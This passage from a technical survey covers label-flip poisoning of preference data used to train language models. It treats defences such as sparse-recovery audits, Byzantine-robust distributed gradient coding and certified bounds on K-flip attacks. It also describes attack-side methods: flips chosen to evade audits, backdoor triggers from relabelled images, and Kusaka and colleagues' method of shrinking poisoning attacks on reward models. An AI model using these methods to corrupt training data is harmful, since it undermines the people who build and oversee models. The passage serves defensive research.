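1. Restricted eigenvalue: the smallest eigenvalue of $A_S^\top A_S$ is some $c_{\min} > 0$, so that no two corrections on S have the same effect.
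2. Irrepresentability: for some η between 0 and 1, $\|A_{S^c}^\top A_S(A_S^\top A_S)^{-1}\|_\infty \le 1-\eta$. The norm is the largest row sum of absolute values, so this covers every pattern of signs.
3. Large errors: every nonzero entry of γ is larger in absolute value than

$$\frac{\lambda\eta}{\sqrt{a\,c_{\min}}} + \lambda\,\big\|(A_S^\top A_S)^{-1}\operatorname{sign}(\gamma_S)\big\|_\infty.$$

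If $\lambda \ge (2\sigma\sqrt a/\eta)\sqrt{\log(Cn)}$, the solution is unique with probability greater than 1 − 2/(Cn). Under the first two conditions, every entry the solution marks as wrong really is wrong. If the third also holds, it marks every wrong entry.

The third condition is hard to meet. With 50,000 examples and ten classes, √log(Cn) ≈ 3.6, so even in the best case, where η, a and c_min all equal 1, the errors must be larger than 14.5σ. A wrong class label changes two entries by 1, so the theorem applies only if σ is below about 0.07. If annotators choose the likelier answer 90% of the time, honest disagreement alone gives σ = 0.3.

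The defender also can't check the first two conditions without knowing S. Coherence is a stricter condition, but it depends only on the features and covers every S of a given size, including one an attacker chose.

Wang and colleagues respond to this problem with a weaker promise, which doesn't require the irrepresentable condition. Knockoffs-SPR tries to keep the expected share of wrong labels among the selected examples below a chosen level q. It splits the data in half, estimates w on one half and tests the other half as follows:

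1. Give each example a second, randomly chosen label that differs from its first.
2. Record the values of λ at which the correction becomes nonzero for the original label, $Z_j$, and for the second label, $\tilde Z_j$. A lower value means a more credible label.
3. Compute $W_j = Z_j \cdot \operatorname{sign}(Z_j - \tilde Z_j)$.

A correct label should beat a random one, so its $W_j$ is usually negative and small. When the original label is wrong, the second label is usually wrong too, and either is about equally likely to look more credible. Wrong labels therefore produce about as many positive values as negative ones. The number of positive values up to some threshold t gives an estimate of how many wrong labels hide among the negative values down to −t. The method uses the largest t for which

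$$\frac{1+\#\{j: 0 < W_j \le t\}}{\max\big(1,\ \#\{j: -t \le W_j < 0\}\big)} \le \frac{C-2}{2C}\,q,$$

and keeps the examples with $W_j$ between −t and 0.

With ten classes, the factor in front of q is 0.4. With two classes it is zero, and no data can satisfy the inequality. A preference pair has only two possible labels, so the other label of a flipped pair is always the true one, and there are never two wrong labels to compare. A refined version of the theorem can handle two classes, but it requires a lower bound on the chance that the true label of a flipped example looks more credible than the false one. An attacker can pick flips for which this chance is small.

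Wang and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with randomly generated label errors. The table gives test accuracy and the share of wrong labels among the examples each method kept.

| Label errors | Accuracy: ordinary training / SPR / Knockoffs-SPR | Wrong labels kept: SPR / Knockoffs-SPR | Average q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, uniform | 81.8% / 94.6% / 94.5% | 0.8% / 1.3% | 5.6% |
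| 80%, uniform | 42.0% / 80.5% / 84.6% | 60.5% / 26.7% | 19.5% |
| 40%, between similar classes | 84.9% / 91.0% / 93.6% | 2.2% / 2.8% | 4.5% |

Knockoffs-SPR met its target in two of the three settings. At 80% errors, its share of wrong labels exceeded the average target, though q varied widely between parts of the data. The theorem uses a random second label, but the experiments used the class that the network rated most likely. With random second labels, the share of wrong labels in the first setting was 23.0%, against a target of 4.3%. The accuracy gains came partly from pretraining on unlabelled images. Without it, accuracy at 80% errors fell from 84.3% to 24.3%.

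### Preference labels are votes

In the mean-shift model, a wrong label adds a fixed amount to a number that the features otherwise predict. A preference label is instead a single vote, and the features predict only its probability. Suppose ten annotators compare answers A and B, and eight prefer A. If an attacker flips one of those eight votes, the data contain seven votes for A and three identical votes for B. Even someone who knows the exact Bradley–Terry probabilities can't tell which of the three the attacker flipped.

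The natural adaptation puts the correction inside the sigmoid. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, model the probability of the observed label as $\sigma(m_i + \delta_i)$. Here $m_i$ is the reward advantage of the answer that the label prefers, and $\delta_i$ is a correction with an ℓ1 penalty. Their method, R³M, alternates between training the reward model and updating the corrections by the formula

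$$\delta_i = \max\big\{\log(1/\lambda - 1) - m_i,\ 0\big\}.$$

This correction is nonzero exactly when the model gives the observed label a probability below 1 − λ, so λ = 0.9 flags labels with a probability below 10%. R³M therefore applies a confidence test during training, and it can't separate a flip from an honest minority vote. It does limit the damage, because a flagged label has a training weight of λ instead of nearly 1. Bukharin and colleagues also built a DPO version, which outperformed ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarization, including with randomly flipped labels.

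The theorem bounds the average error but doesn't guarantee that the nonzero corrections fall on the flipped labels. For D combinations of prompt and response, the squared reward error plus the average squared error in the corrections is at most a constant times (K* + D)/n. With the theorem's choice of λ = 1/n, raising one δ_i from zero by a small amount t lowers the average loss by less than t/n but raises the penalty by t/n. The optimum therefore sets every correction to zero, and the fit identifies no flips. The bound still holds because the theorem assumes that the true corrections have limited size, so ignoring K* of them adds only on the order of K*/n to the error.

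### Audits against chosen flips

Wang and colleagues used random errors. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested label audits against FLIP, an attack that chooses which CIFAR-10 labels to change. The attacker changes 1,500 labels (3%) and no images. Adding a faint pattern to a test image then makes the trained classifier assign that image to the attacker's chosen class. When the goal was to have trucks classified as deer, this worked on 99.7% of the images. The defender has no labels known to be clean and doesn't know that an attack took place.

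The choice of features mattered more than the choice of test. One audit compares each label with those of the most similar images. Dey and Islam measured its AUROC, the probability that a random flipped label looks more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. For an attack that relabels dogs as cats, the audit scored 0.546 on features from the network trained on the corrupted labels. It scored 0.995 on features from the same network trained on clean labels, and 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without those labels. Training on the flipped labels had moved the features of the flipped images toward their false classes, which hid the errors. The mean-shift theorems assume that X is fixed and unrelated to the errors, and features learned from the corrupted labels break that assumption.

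With the DINOv2 features, an audit that compares each image with the average of its labelled class did better still. Catching 90% of the flips required deleting 69 clean examples in the truck attack and 2,082 in the dog attack. Before retraining, Dey and Islam deleted the 2,981 most suspicious examples in the truck attack and the 2,728 most suspicious in the dog attack. This reduced the truck attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%, but the dog attack still worked 24.3% of the time.

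Dey and Islam offer a partial explanation for the difference. They counted the images an attacker could relabel without making them look unusual, meaning at least half of the most similar images already carry the new label. By this test, 265 dogs could pass as cats, but no trucks could pass as deer. In the other two attacks, 72 and 82 images could pass, and about a quarter of the attack survived there too. The count therefore separated full from partial success, though only one of the four attacks had a count of zero.

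An attacker who knows the audit can choose flips that avoid it. When Dey and Islam restricted the dog attack to flips that the class-average audit scores as ordinary, the audit found 1.4% of them. The cruder comparison with similar images found 58.5% of the same flips. It was also harder to evade, since only 5 flips could stay below its threshold, compared with 579 for the class-average audit.

Attacks that hide their flips succeed less often. In a further test, the defender deleted 5% of the data, and attacks designed to avoid an audit succeeded 14% to 24% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the unrestricted attack without any defence. But the deletions themselves lowered the hidden attacks' success by only 4 to 5 percentage points. Finding more of the flips hardly helped either. Against flips designed to avoid the class-average audit, one audit caught 45.0% and the other 28.4%, yet the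 attack's success after retraining differed by only about two points, which was within the variation between runs. The defence by Yang and colleagues limits how much any K flips can change the trained model, without trying to identify them.

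## Can corrupted gradients from untrusted machines be identified exactly?

Corrupted gradients can be identified exactly if enough machines do overlapping work. The designer of a training system decides which machine computes what, and this assignment determines the dictionary of the sparse recovery problem. In the flip problem of Yang and colleagues, the prompts and answers determine the dictionary instead.

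In distributed training, a central server sends the current parameters to N machines. Each machine computes the gradient on its share of the examples, and the server adds up the reports and updates the model. Up to s machines are malicious, or "Byzantine", and can report anything. A single malicious machine can ruin ordinary training. If nine machines report a gradient g and the tenth reports −100g, the total is −91g, and the model moves in the wrong direction. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the malicious machines can cooperate, have unlimited computing power, and fully know the data and the defences.

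### Copies and majority votes

Suppose at most one of three machines is malicious, and all three must compute the same gradient, (2, −1). At least two machines are honest and report (2, −1), so the server accepts the value that at least two machines report. If the third report differs, it came from the malicious machine.

DRACO divides the machines into groups of 2s + 1, and every machine in a group computes the total gradient for the same examples. If at most s machines are corrupted, at least s + 1 in each group are honest, so the majority value is always correct. Adding the majority values from all groups gives the exact gradient, so training produces the same model as it would without an attack.

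Chen and colleagues prove that if up to s machines may be malicious, every example must go to at least 2s + 1 machines for the server to recover the exact gradient, however the machines encode their reports. For example, if one of two machines reports (2, −1) and the other reports (5, 3), the server can't tell which is honest. In general, with 2s copies, s machines can report g while the other s report g′, and either half could be malicious. Machines that don't have the example can't help, because their reports are the same whether its true gradient is g or g′.

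Voting also requires honest machines to produce identical results, down to the last digit. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on the order of addition. Honest machines with different hardware can therefore produce different results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a software library that fixes the order of operations on all hardware.

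### Parity checks

Error-correcting codes can do the same job with less storage. *Data Encoding for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization* (Data, Song and Diggavi, 2019) describes a code that stores mixtures of examples instead of copies. Suppose the server needs the inner products of two examples, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with the parameters w, and one machine may be malicious. Voting would require storing six vectors, while the code below requires four. In this example, the correct inner products are 5 and 1, and machine 3 is malicious.

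| Machine | Stored vector | Correct report | Actual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1 + 2x_2$ | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | $-2x_1 - 3x_2$ | −13 | −13 |
| 3 | $x_1$ | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

The server computes two sums, one of the reports and one of the reports after multiplying each by its machine's number. Both sums are zero when the reports are correct, whatever the inner products are. Here they are 4 and 12. An error of 4 from machine 3 adds 4 to the first sum and 3 × 4 to the second, so dividing 12 by 4 gives the machine's number. The server can then subtract the error from that machine's report.

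In general, let u be the vector of correct reports and e the vector of errors, with at most s nonzero entries. The designer chooses a parity-check matrix F for which Fu = 0 for every possible u. The server receives u + e and computes

$$F(u+e) = Fe.$$

The mean-shift regression used the same step, with I − H cancelling the part that the features explain. What remains is a sparse recovery problem with F as the dictionary, and e is its only solution with at most s nonzero entries if any 2s columns of F are linearly independent. The proof is short:

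1. If Fe = Fe′ and both vectors have at most s nonzero entries, then e − e′ has at most 2s nonzero entries and F(e − e′) = 0.
2. Any 2s columns of F are independent, so e − e′ = 0.

The condition is also necessary. If some 2s columns are dependent, splitting the dependency in half gives two different errors with the same checks.

A Vandermonde matrix with only 2s rows meets the condition that any 2s columns are linearly independent. Each machine gets a different number z, and its column is $(1, z, z^2, \ldots, z^{2s-1})$. If 2s of these columns were dependent, some nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2s − 1 would have 2s roots, which is impossible. Data and colleagues use a known algorithm that finds the errors in roughly N² steps.

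These columns can be nearly parallel. With two malicious machines, the cosine between the columns for z = 3 and z = 4 is above 0.99, but the coherence condition requires less than 1/3. Exact arithmetic can still separate them, but rounding makes this harder. *Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers* (2026) proves a similar error-correction guarantee only for the case without precision noise.

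In practice, each machine reports a long vector. The same malicious machines cause the errors in all entries, so the server can search for them once instead of decoding each entry separately. To do this, it combines the checks for all entries using random weights. With probability 1, a malicious machine's errors don't cancel out in this combination.

### What the code saves, and where it works

With N machines, s of them malicious, the code recovers N − 2s numbers from N reports. Computing a gradient takes two rounds, each with its own encoded copy of the data, so total storage is about 2N/(N − 2s) times the dataset size. For 1,000 machines with 100 malicious, storage is 2.5 times the dataset size, compared with 201 times for DRACO. For 150 machines with 50 malicious, it is 6 times, compared with 101. The advantage over DRACO disappears as the malicious share approaches one half.

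This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Chen and colleagues. In the table, $x_1$ still goes to three machines, but two of them store it mixed with $x_2$, which saves space.

Mixing examples works only if the machines' calculations are linear. In a generalized linear model, such as logistic regression, the loss on each example depends on the parameters through one inner product. The machines compute these inner products, the server applies the nonlinear part of the loss, and the machines then multiply the result by the transposed data matrix. Log-linear DPO has this form, but a full neural network doesn't.

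For neural networks, DRACO can use a cyclic code instead of voting. Each machine computes 2s + 1 ordinary gradients and sends one weighted combination of them. A parity check again cancels the honest reports. This takes as much gradient computation as voting, because the code combines gradients only after the machines have computed them.

### Overhead and accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested DRACO on 45 Amazon cloud machines, up to five of which sent false gradients in each step. They compared it with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients sent. The table shows the average seconds per training step for ResNet-152, a large image classifier, when five machines sent gradients with −100 in every entry.

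| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging, no protection | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| DRACO, majority vote | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
| DRACO, cyclic code | 23.1 | 39.4 | 12.6 | 75.0 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |

With majority voting, a step took 2.3 times as long as without protection. This figure understates DRACO's computational overhead, because communication took up most of the time in ordinary training. Computing the gradients took about 13 times as long, roughly in line with the 11 copies that five malicious machines require. On a system that spends most of its time computing gradients, a step would take closer to 11 times as long.

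In the reported comparisons, DRACO reached given accuracy levels 1.9 to 19 times as fast as the geometric median. When malicious machines sent −100 times the true gradient, the ResNet-18 classifier reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with DRACO but never did with the geometric median, even with only one malicious machine.

Data and colleagues measured only running time, because exact gradients leave accuracy unchanged. They used 15 machines and a regression with 20,000 examples and 22,000 features. As the number of malicious machines rose from one to six, the slowest machine's time per gradient rose 18-fold, from 0.05 to 0.89 seconds, although the storage formula predicts only about a fourfold increase in the data each machine holds.

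### Getting by with fewer copies

The lower bound of 2s + 1 copies applies when the server computes no gradients itself. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number to s + 1 by letting the server compute a few.

Suppose two machines report different gradient totals for the same eight examples. The server requests their totals for the first four and works out the totals for the last four by subtraction. The machines must disagree on at least one half, and the server repeats the procedure there. After three halvings, it reaches a single example on which they disagree. It computes that gradient itself and excludes any machine that got it wrong. A million examples would take about 20 halvings. Each local computation exposes at least one malicious machine, so if there are s malicious machines, the server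 needs at most s local computations. After that, all the remaining machines agree, and at least one of them is honest.

Extra copies reduce the server's work. With s malicious machines and s + u copies, the server needs at most s/u local computations, rounded down. If four machines are malicious, it needs at most four local computations with five copies, two with six, and none with nine. Hofmeister and colleagues prove that this trade-off is optimal when machines work in groups on identical data.

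*Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran, 2025) studies overlapping assignments, in which each machine shares some tasks with its neighbours in a circle. Its method recovers every individual result as well as the total. With ten malicious machines, 11 copies and as many tasks as machines, it needs at most six local computations, compared with ten in the group design. This saving disappears when tasks greatly outnumber machines. In the basic version, the machines report all their individual results, but a modified version needs much less communication and no more local computations.

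Arun and colleagues' method also needs only one honest machine. When machines disagree about the output of a whole program, such as a training run, an arbitration procedure determines which output is correct.

*Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding* (2026) solves an easier problem, recovering exact gradients when some machines respond too slowly. The server knows which reports are missing, so s + 1 copies are enough without any local computation.

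### Averaging without naming culprits

Robust averaging doesn't require copies, but it introduces a small error. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each gradient entry, and the trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values before averaging. Suppose four honest machines report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one entry, and a malicious machine reports −100. The ordinary mean is −19.2, but the median is 1.0, as is the trimmed mean with one value removed from each end. The honest average is 1.05, so both methods reduce the error to 0.05.

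The median and the trimmed mean also don't identify the malicious machine. Both would still be 1.0 if it reported 0.8 instead of −100, and the trimmed mean discards the honest report of 1.2 in either case.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that the trimmed mean has an error of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt h} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{hN}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where α is the malicious share and h is the number of examples on each machine. Adding machines shrinks only the second term. The result assumes that the honest gradients follow a well-behaved distribution. Under weaker assumptions, the error of both methods can grow with the square root of the number of features, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). The best robust estimators avoid this factor, which would be about 20 for 384 features.

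Newer methods combine some redundancy with robust averaging, but they don't recover the exact gradient. In *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026), machines compute overlapping sets of gradients and send coded combinations, which the server averages robustly. This gives a lower error than earlier methods, and a variant compresses the messages to reduce communication. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) also combines coding with robust averaging.

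Statistical tests can flag machines as malicious, but they make mistakes. *SENTINEL* (2026) uses an adaptive threshold to flag machines while they train a language model together. In runs of 30,000 steps on two small models, its F1 score was above 81%. This score combines the share of flagged machines that were malicious with the share of malicious machines that it flagged. An exact code would score 100% on machines that send false reports, if there are at most s of them.

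### Why flipped labels pass every check

None of the exact schemes can detect a label that an annotator flipped before the server distributed the data. If three honest machines receive the same preference pair with the same flipped label, all three compute the same wrong gradient and the vote is unanimous. Parity checks also miss the flip, because they come out to zero whenever the reports are consistent with the stored data, whether or not its labels are correct.

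The result is different if a malicious machine flips labels only in its own copy. Its report is inconsistent with the others, so the server can identify it. Data and colleagues assume that an attacker who can switch between machines cannot change their stored data, because otherwise the attacker could eventually corrupt all of it.

Robust averaging may not help against flipped labels. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that if the machines hold sufficiently different data, the ordinary mean has an error of the best possible order. In experiments, robust methods did not always beat it. One reason is that a flipped label can change a gradient by only a limited amount. In log-linear DPO, it adds one atom of length at most 2β, whereas a malicious machine can report a vector of any length. Robust methods may also discard unusual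 reports from honest machines, which does more harm when the machines' data differ.

Having several annotators label the same pairs wouldn't give the same guarantee as having several machines compute the same gradients, because honest annotators can disagree about which answer is better. A developer could have 2s + 1 annotators judge every pair, but if one of three annotators is malicious, the two honest ones may split, and the malicious one then decides the vote.

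## When can no attack within the budget reach its target?

No attack with K flips can reach its target if K flips together cannot move the gradient far enough. Yang and colleagues count an attack on θ† as successful if it brings the gradient there to within ε of zero, so that $\|Vx+g^\dagger\| \le \varepsilon$. The triangle inequality then gives

$$\|Vx\| \ \ge\ \|g^\dagger\| - \|Vx+g^\dagger\| \ \ge\ \|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon.$$

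We call the right-hand side the required shift. A certificate needs an upper bound on $\|Vx\|$ that holds for every choice of K flips. If that bound is below the required shift, no K-flip attack can reach its target.

### Three limits on what K flips can do

The norm bound uses only the lengths of the atoms. Features have length at most 1, so two responses' features differ by at most 2, and every atom has length at most 2β. K atoms add up to a vector of length at most 2βK, so the attacker needs at least

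$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

flips. Anyone who has the dataset can replace 2β with B, the length of the longest atom, which is often smaller. Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller β weakens each flip and so raises this minimum for a fixed g†. But g† also depends on β. The part that comes from the data shrinks in roughly the same proportion, so a smaller β helps mainly when the λ penalty makes up much of g†.

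The spectral bound uses the spectral norm ‖V‖, the largest factor by which V can stretch a vector. A vector x with K ones has length √K, so $\|Vx\| \le \sqrt K\,\|V\|$. K flips therefore cannot succeed if $\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon > \sqrt K\,\|V\|$.

The coherence bound takes account of how much the atoms overlap. Let S be the set of flipped labels. Expanding the squared length gives

$$\|Vx\|^2 = \sum_{i \in S}\|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \ne j \in S}\langle v_i, v_j\rangle \ \le\ B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big),$$

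because there are at most K squared lengths, each at most B², and K(K − 1) inner products, each at most μB². K flips cannot succeed if $(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon)^2$ exceeds the right-hand side.

The table compares the three limits on ‖Vx‖ for the synthetic dictionary from the greedy experiments, where μ ≈ 0.197. Yang and colleagues don't report the dictionary's spectral norm, but a random 200 × 200 matrix with columns of length 1 has a spectral norm of about 2.

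| Flips | Norm bound | Spectral bound | Coherence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 60 | 60.0 | 15.5 | 27.5 |

If the required shift is 6, the coherence bound proves that ten flips are not enough, but the other two bounds do not. The coherence and spectral bounds are equal when $1+\mu(K-1) = \|V\|^2/B^2$, which happens here at K ≈ 16.2, so the coherence bound is tighter up to 16 flips and the spectral bound from 17.

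On real preference data, the coherence bound may improve little on the norm bound. For ten atoms of length 1, the norm bound is 10, while the coherence bound is 9.1 at the coherence of the random Stanford subset (0.807) and 5.8 at that of the low-coherence subset (0.263). If annotators compared all three pairs from even one set of three answers, the coherence μ is at least 0.5, so the coherence bound is at most 29% below the norm bound.

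Low coherence helps recovery and certification for the same reason. Atoms that point in different directions are easy to tell apart, and they also add up to less. For atoms of equal length, greedy search provably finds K flips if μ < 1/(2K − 1). Under that condition,

$$K + \mu K(K-1) \ <\ K + \frac{K(K-1)}{2K-1} \ <\ 1.5K,$$

so the flips move the gradient by less than $B\sqrt{1.5K}$. For ten flips, that is 3.9B, while ten parallel atoms could move it by 10B. Flips that the theorem guarantees an algorithm can find are therefore fairly weak ones.

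The proof still works with the largest positive cosine between two atoms in place of μ, or with zero if all the cosines are negative. Negative cosines can be left out because, for example, two atoms with a cosine of −0.9 raise μ but largely cancel each other.

### Counting only movement toward the target

The three bounds limit movement in any direction, but an attacker needs movement in the direction of −g†. Counting only that part gives a sharper test. Let $u = -g^\dagger/\|g^\dagger\|$ be this direction, and let $p_i = \langle v_i, u\rangle$ be the projection of atom i on it. If an attack succeeds, the vector Vx + g† has length at most ε, so its component along u is at least −ε. This means

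$$\sum_i x_i p_i \ \ge\ \|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon.$$

With at most K flips, the left-hand side cannot exceed the sum of the K largest positive projections. If that sum is less than the required shift, no attack within the budget can reach its target.

If the four atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), an attacker cannot produce exactly (1.8, 0) with two flips. The atoms' projections onto the target direction are 1, 0, 0.6 and 0.6, and the two largest add up to only 1.6. The norm, spectral and coherence bounds don't rule out this target, because they allow movements of up to 2, 2.14 and 1.90, all more than 1.8.

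The projection test is at least as strong as the other three. The sum of the K largest positive projections is the component along u of a K-flip shift, so it can't exceed that shift's length, which the other three bounds all limit. The test also takes little compute, since it needs only one inner product per atom and a search for the K largest values.

The difference can be large at realistic sizes. Suppose there are 160,000 atoms of length 1 in 384 dimensions, pointing in random directions except for a slight common tilt that gives their average a length of 0.1. The attacker wants to undo the training and return the model to the reference policy. Then −g† is half the sum of all the atoms and has length 8,000. With ε = 0, the certificates rule out approximately the following numbers of flips.

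| Certificate | Flips ruled out | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 8,000 | 5% |
| Coherence (μ ≈ 0.33) | 14,000 | 9% |
| Spectral (‖V‖ ≈ 45) | 32,000 | 20% |
| Projection | 51,000 | 32% |

The projection test is nearly exact here. Flipping the roughly 51,000 pairs with the largest projections would cancel all but about 2% of g†, because the components perpendicular to g† mostly cancel each other out across so many random atoms.

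### Other directions and the linear relaxation

Any other direction gives a valid test too. For a vector h of length 1, a successful attack needs

$$\langle h, -g^\dagger\rangle - \varepsilon \ \le\ \text{the sum of the } K \text{ largest positive values of } \langle v_i, h\rangle.$$

Another direction can rule out an attack when the target's own direction, u, does not. Suppose the attacker has three flips and three copies of the atom (1, 0), and the target shift is (1, 1). Along u, the atoms' projections add up to 2.12, more than the 1.41 required. But along (0, 1), they add up to 0, less than the 1 required, so no attack exists.

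Trying every direction rules out exactly the same targets as the linear relaxation, in which the attacker may use fractions of a flip. Allowing fractions that total at most K doesn't increase the sum of the K largest projections, so a test that rules out every whole-flip attack also rules out every fractional one. Conversely, the shifts that fractional attacks can produce form a convex set, so if the target is farther than ε from that set, a plane separates the two, and the direction perpendicular to the plane gives a successful test.

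For exact attacks, this is the linear program from the section on convex methods. If its smallest total is above K, no exact K-flip attack exists. A defender can therefore use this relaxation to rule out attacks even when its fractional answer fails to identify the true flips.

No test of this kind can detect that an attack is impossible only because flips come in whole numbers. In the example with four atoms, the linear program reaches (1.8, 0) with a total of 2.33 flips. This proves that an exact attack needs at least three flips, but no set of whole flips reaches that target.

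### From one target to every K-flip attack

Each certificate so far excludes one target, not all harm, but strong convexity extends the limits on ‖Vx‖ to every target at once. Let θ* be the clean solution and $\hat\theta_x$ the solution after the flips x. The clean gradient at θ* is zero, so the attacked gradient there is Vx. The earlier argument that turned a leftover gradient into a parameter error now gives

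$$\|\hat\theta_x - \theta^*\| \ \le\ \frac{\|Vx\|}{m} \ \le\ \frac{R_K}{m},$$

where $R_K$ is the smallest of the norm, spectral and coherence limits. K flips cannot move the trained parameters out of this ball, whatever the attacker wants. In log-linear DPO, the policy error is at most the parameter error, so it obeys the same limit. The log-odds between any two answers to a prompt change by at most $2R_K/m$. If the clean model prefers one answer by more than that, K flips cannot reverse the preference.

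The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For example, with the same 160,000 atoms, β = 1 and a penalty of 0.001 on the average loss, the penalty on the summed loss is 160, so m is at least 160.

| Flips | Limit on ‖Vx‖ | Limit on policy error (maximum possible: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 15.5 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 58 | 0.36 |
| 480 | 276 | 1.7 |

For 480 flips, or 0.3% of the labels, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The data also add curvature, but even if every margin stayed near zero, they would raise m by only about 100 in the weakest direction, which would shrink the limits by less than 40%.

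### Which quantities survive corruption

Because a flip only reverses an atom, B and μ stay the same. The spectral norm also stays the same, because reversing columns of V is equivalent to changing signs in x, which doesn't change the length of x. The curvature at each θ doesn't depend on the labels either. A defender can therefore compute $R_K/m$ from corrupted data. If at most K labels are wrong, the clean solution lies within that distance of the model the defender trained.

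The defender cannot compute g† this way because g† is the gradient on the clean labels. The signed projections and the largest positive cosine can also change. A developer who still has the clean labels, for example just before uploading them to an outside training platform, can run every test directly.

A defender who has only the corrupted labels can still use the tests, because undoing at most K flips also changes at most K labels. The defender can pick any candidate θ′, compute the gradient and projections at θ′ from the observed labels, and test whether at most K flips could reach it. If the test rules this out, θ′ is not the clean solution.

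In the ten-pair example from the section on gradient shifts, five flips made the model indifferent between the two responses. On the flipped data, the gradient at θ′ = 2 is 5.8, and each flip can change it by only 1, so five flips cannot bring it to zero. A defender who assumes at most five flips can therefore rule out θ′ = 2 as the solution on the honest labels. The true clean solution, 1.63, is not ruled out, because the gradient there is exactly 5.

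### The cheapest labels for a given reward model

Kusaka and colleagues study the minimum number of flips from the attacker's side. Their method for shrinking an existing attack, mentioned earlier, looks for the cheapest labels that produce the same reward model. Let $\eta_O$ and $\eta_A$ list the probabilities, before and after the attack, that an annotator prefers the first answer in each pair. Let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the feature differences Δψ. With fixed features, the problem is

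$$\min_\zeta \|\zeta\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi(\eta_A - \eta_O), \quad 0 \le \eta_O + \zeta \le 1,$$

where ζ is the change in the probabilities and $\|\zeta\|_1$ is the total size of that change. Each column of Φ is an atom, up to its sign and the factor β. For pairs with one label each, this is the same linear program as before, with the shift produced by the existing attack as its target.

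Their lower bound has a short proof. Let q be the projection of $\eta_A-\eta_O$ onto the row space of Φ. This is the part of the attack that affects the reward model, and the rest changes labels without any effect. Every ζ that meets the first constraint has the same projection q, so

$$\|q\|_2^2 = \langle q, \zeta\rangle \le \|q\|_\infty\,\|\zeta\|_1, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \|\zeta\|_1 \ge \frac{\|q\|_2^2}{\|q\|_\infty},$$

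where $\|q\|_\infty$ is the largest entry of q in absolute value. This is another test in a single direction. The entries of q are the labels' contributions in that direction, and the bound treats every flip as if it were as strong as the strongest one.

Kusaka and colleagues use the bound to describe the reward models a developer should be prepared for after letting an untrusted person annotate k pairs. The bound proves only that the attacker cannot reach models outside the region it defines. Some models inside the region may also be unreachable.

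The upper bound comes from using q itself as the change, if possible. If q would push some probabilities below 0 or above 1, it is mixed with the original attack until they all stay within those limits. Mixing works only if the attack leaves some room between its own probabilities and the limits. With one annotator per pair and whole-label flips, all of the attack's probabilities are already 0 or 1, so unless q fits by itself, the upper bound is just the original number of flips.

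Adding features can't reduce the number of flips needed to reach a given reward function, because it adds equations that the flips must satisfy. Training the features along with the reward can greatly reduce that number. Kusaka and colleagues show that in the worst case only one equation remains, in which each pair is weighted by its reward difference under the target. The smallest successful attack then flips the pairs whose labels the target reward contradicts most strongly.

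The lower bound from this single equation also applies to neural reward models with a linear last layer. Such a model can always rescale its rewards, and the equation is the requirement that rescaling cannot improve the loss at a minimum. Kusaka and colleagues caution that the bound may be far too pessimistic for a defender, because suitable features may not exist and training may not end at the attacker's chosen minimum.

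### Shrinking existing attacks

To turn the theory into an attack, Kusaka and colleagues solve the program, round each probability to a value that the available annotators can produce, and flip labels to match. With one annotator per pair, each probability rounds to 0 or 1. They call the method Poisoning Cost Minimization, and it works on any existing label-flip attack.

They first tested it on random features, with attacks that flipped about 10% of the labels. Before rounding, the minimum cost lay between the lower bound and $\|q\|_1$, which were a factor of three to four apart. The method began to save flips when there were about five times as many pairs as features. Rounding had little effect on large datasets. Even with one annotator per pair, the predicted preferences differed from those under the original attack by only about a tenth of that attack's effect.

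The table lists the language-model results by dataset and model, ordered from the most to the fewest pairs per feature. The original attack flipped 5% of the labels.

| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Increase in answer length, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55%, 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108%, 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163%, 127% |
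| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44%, 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29%, 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25%, 37% |

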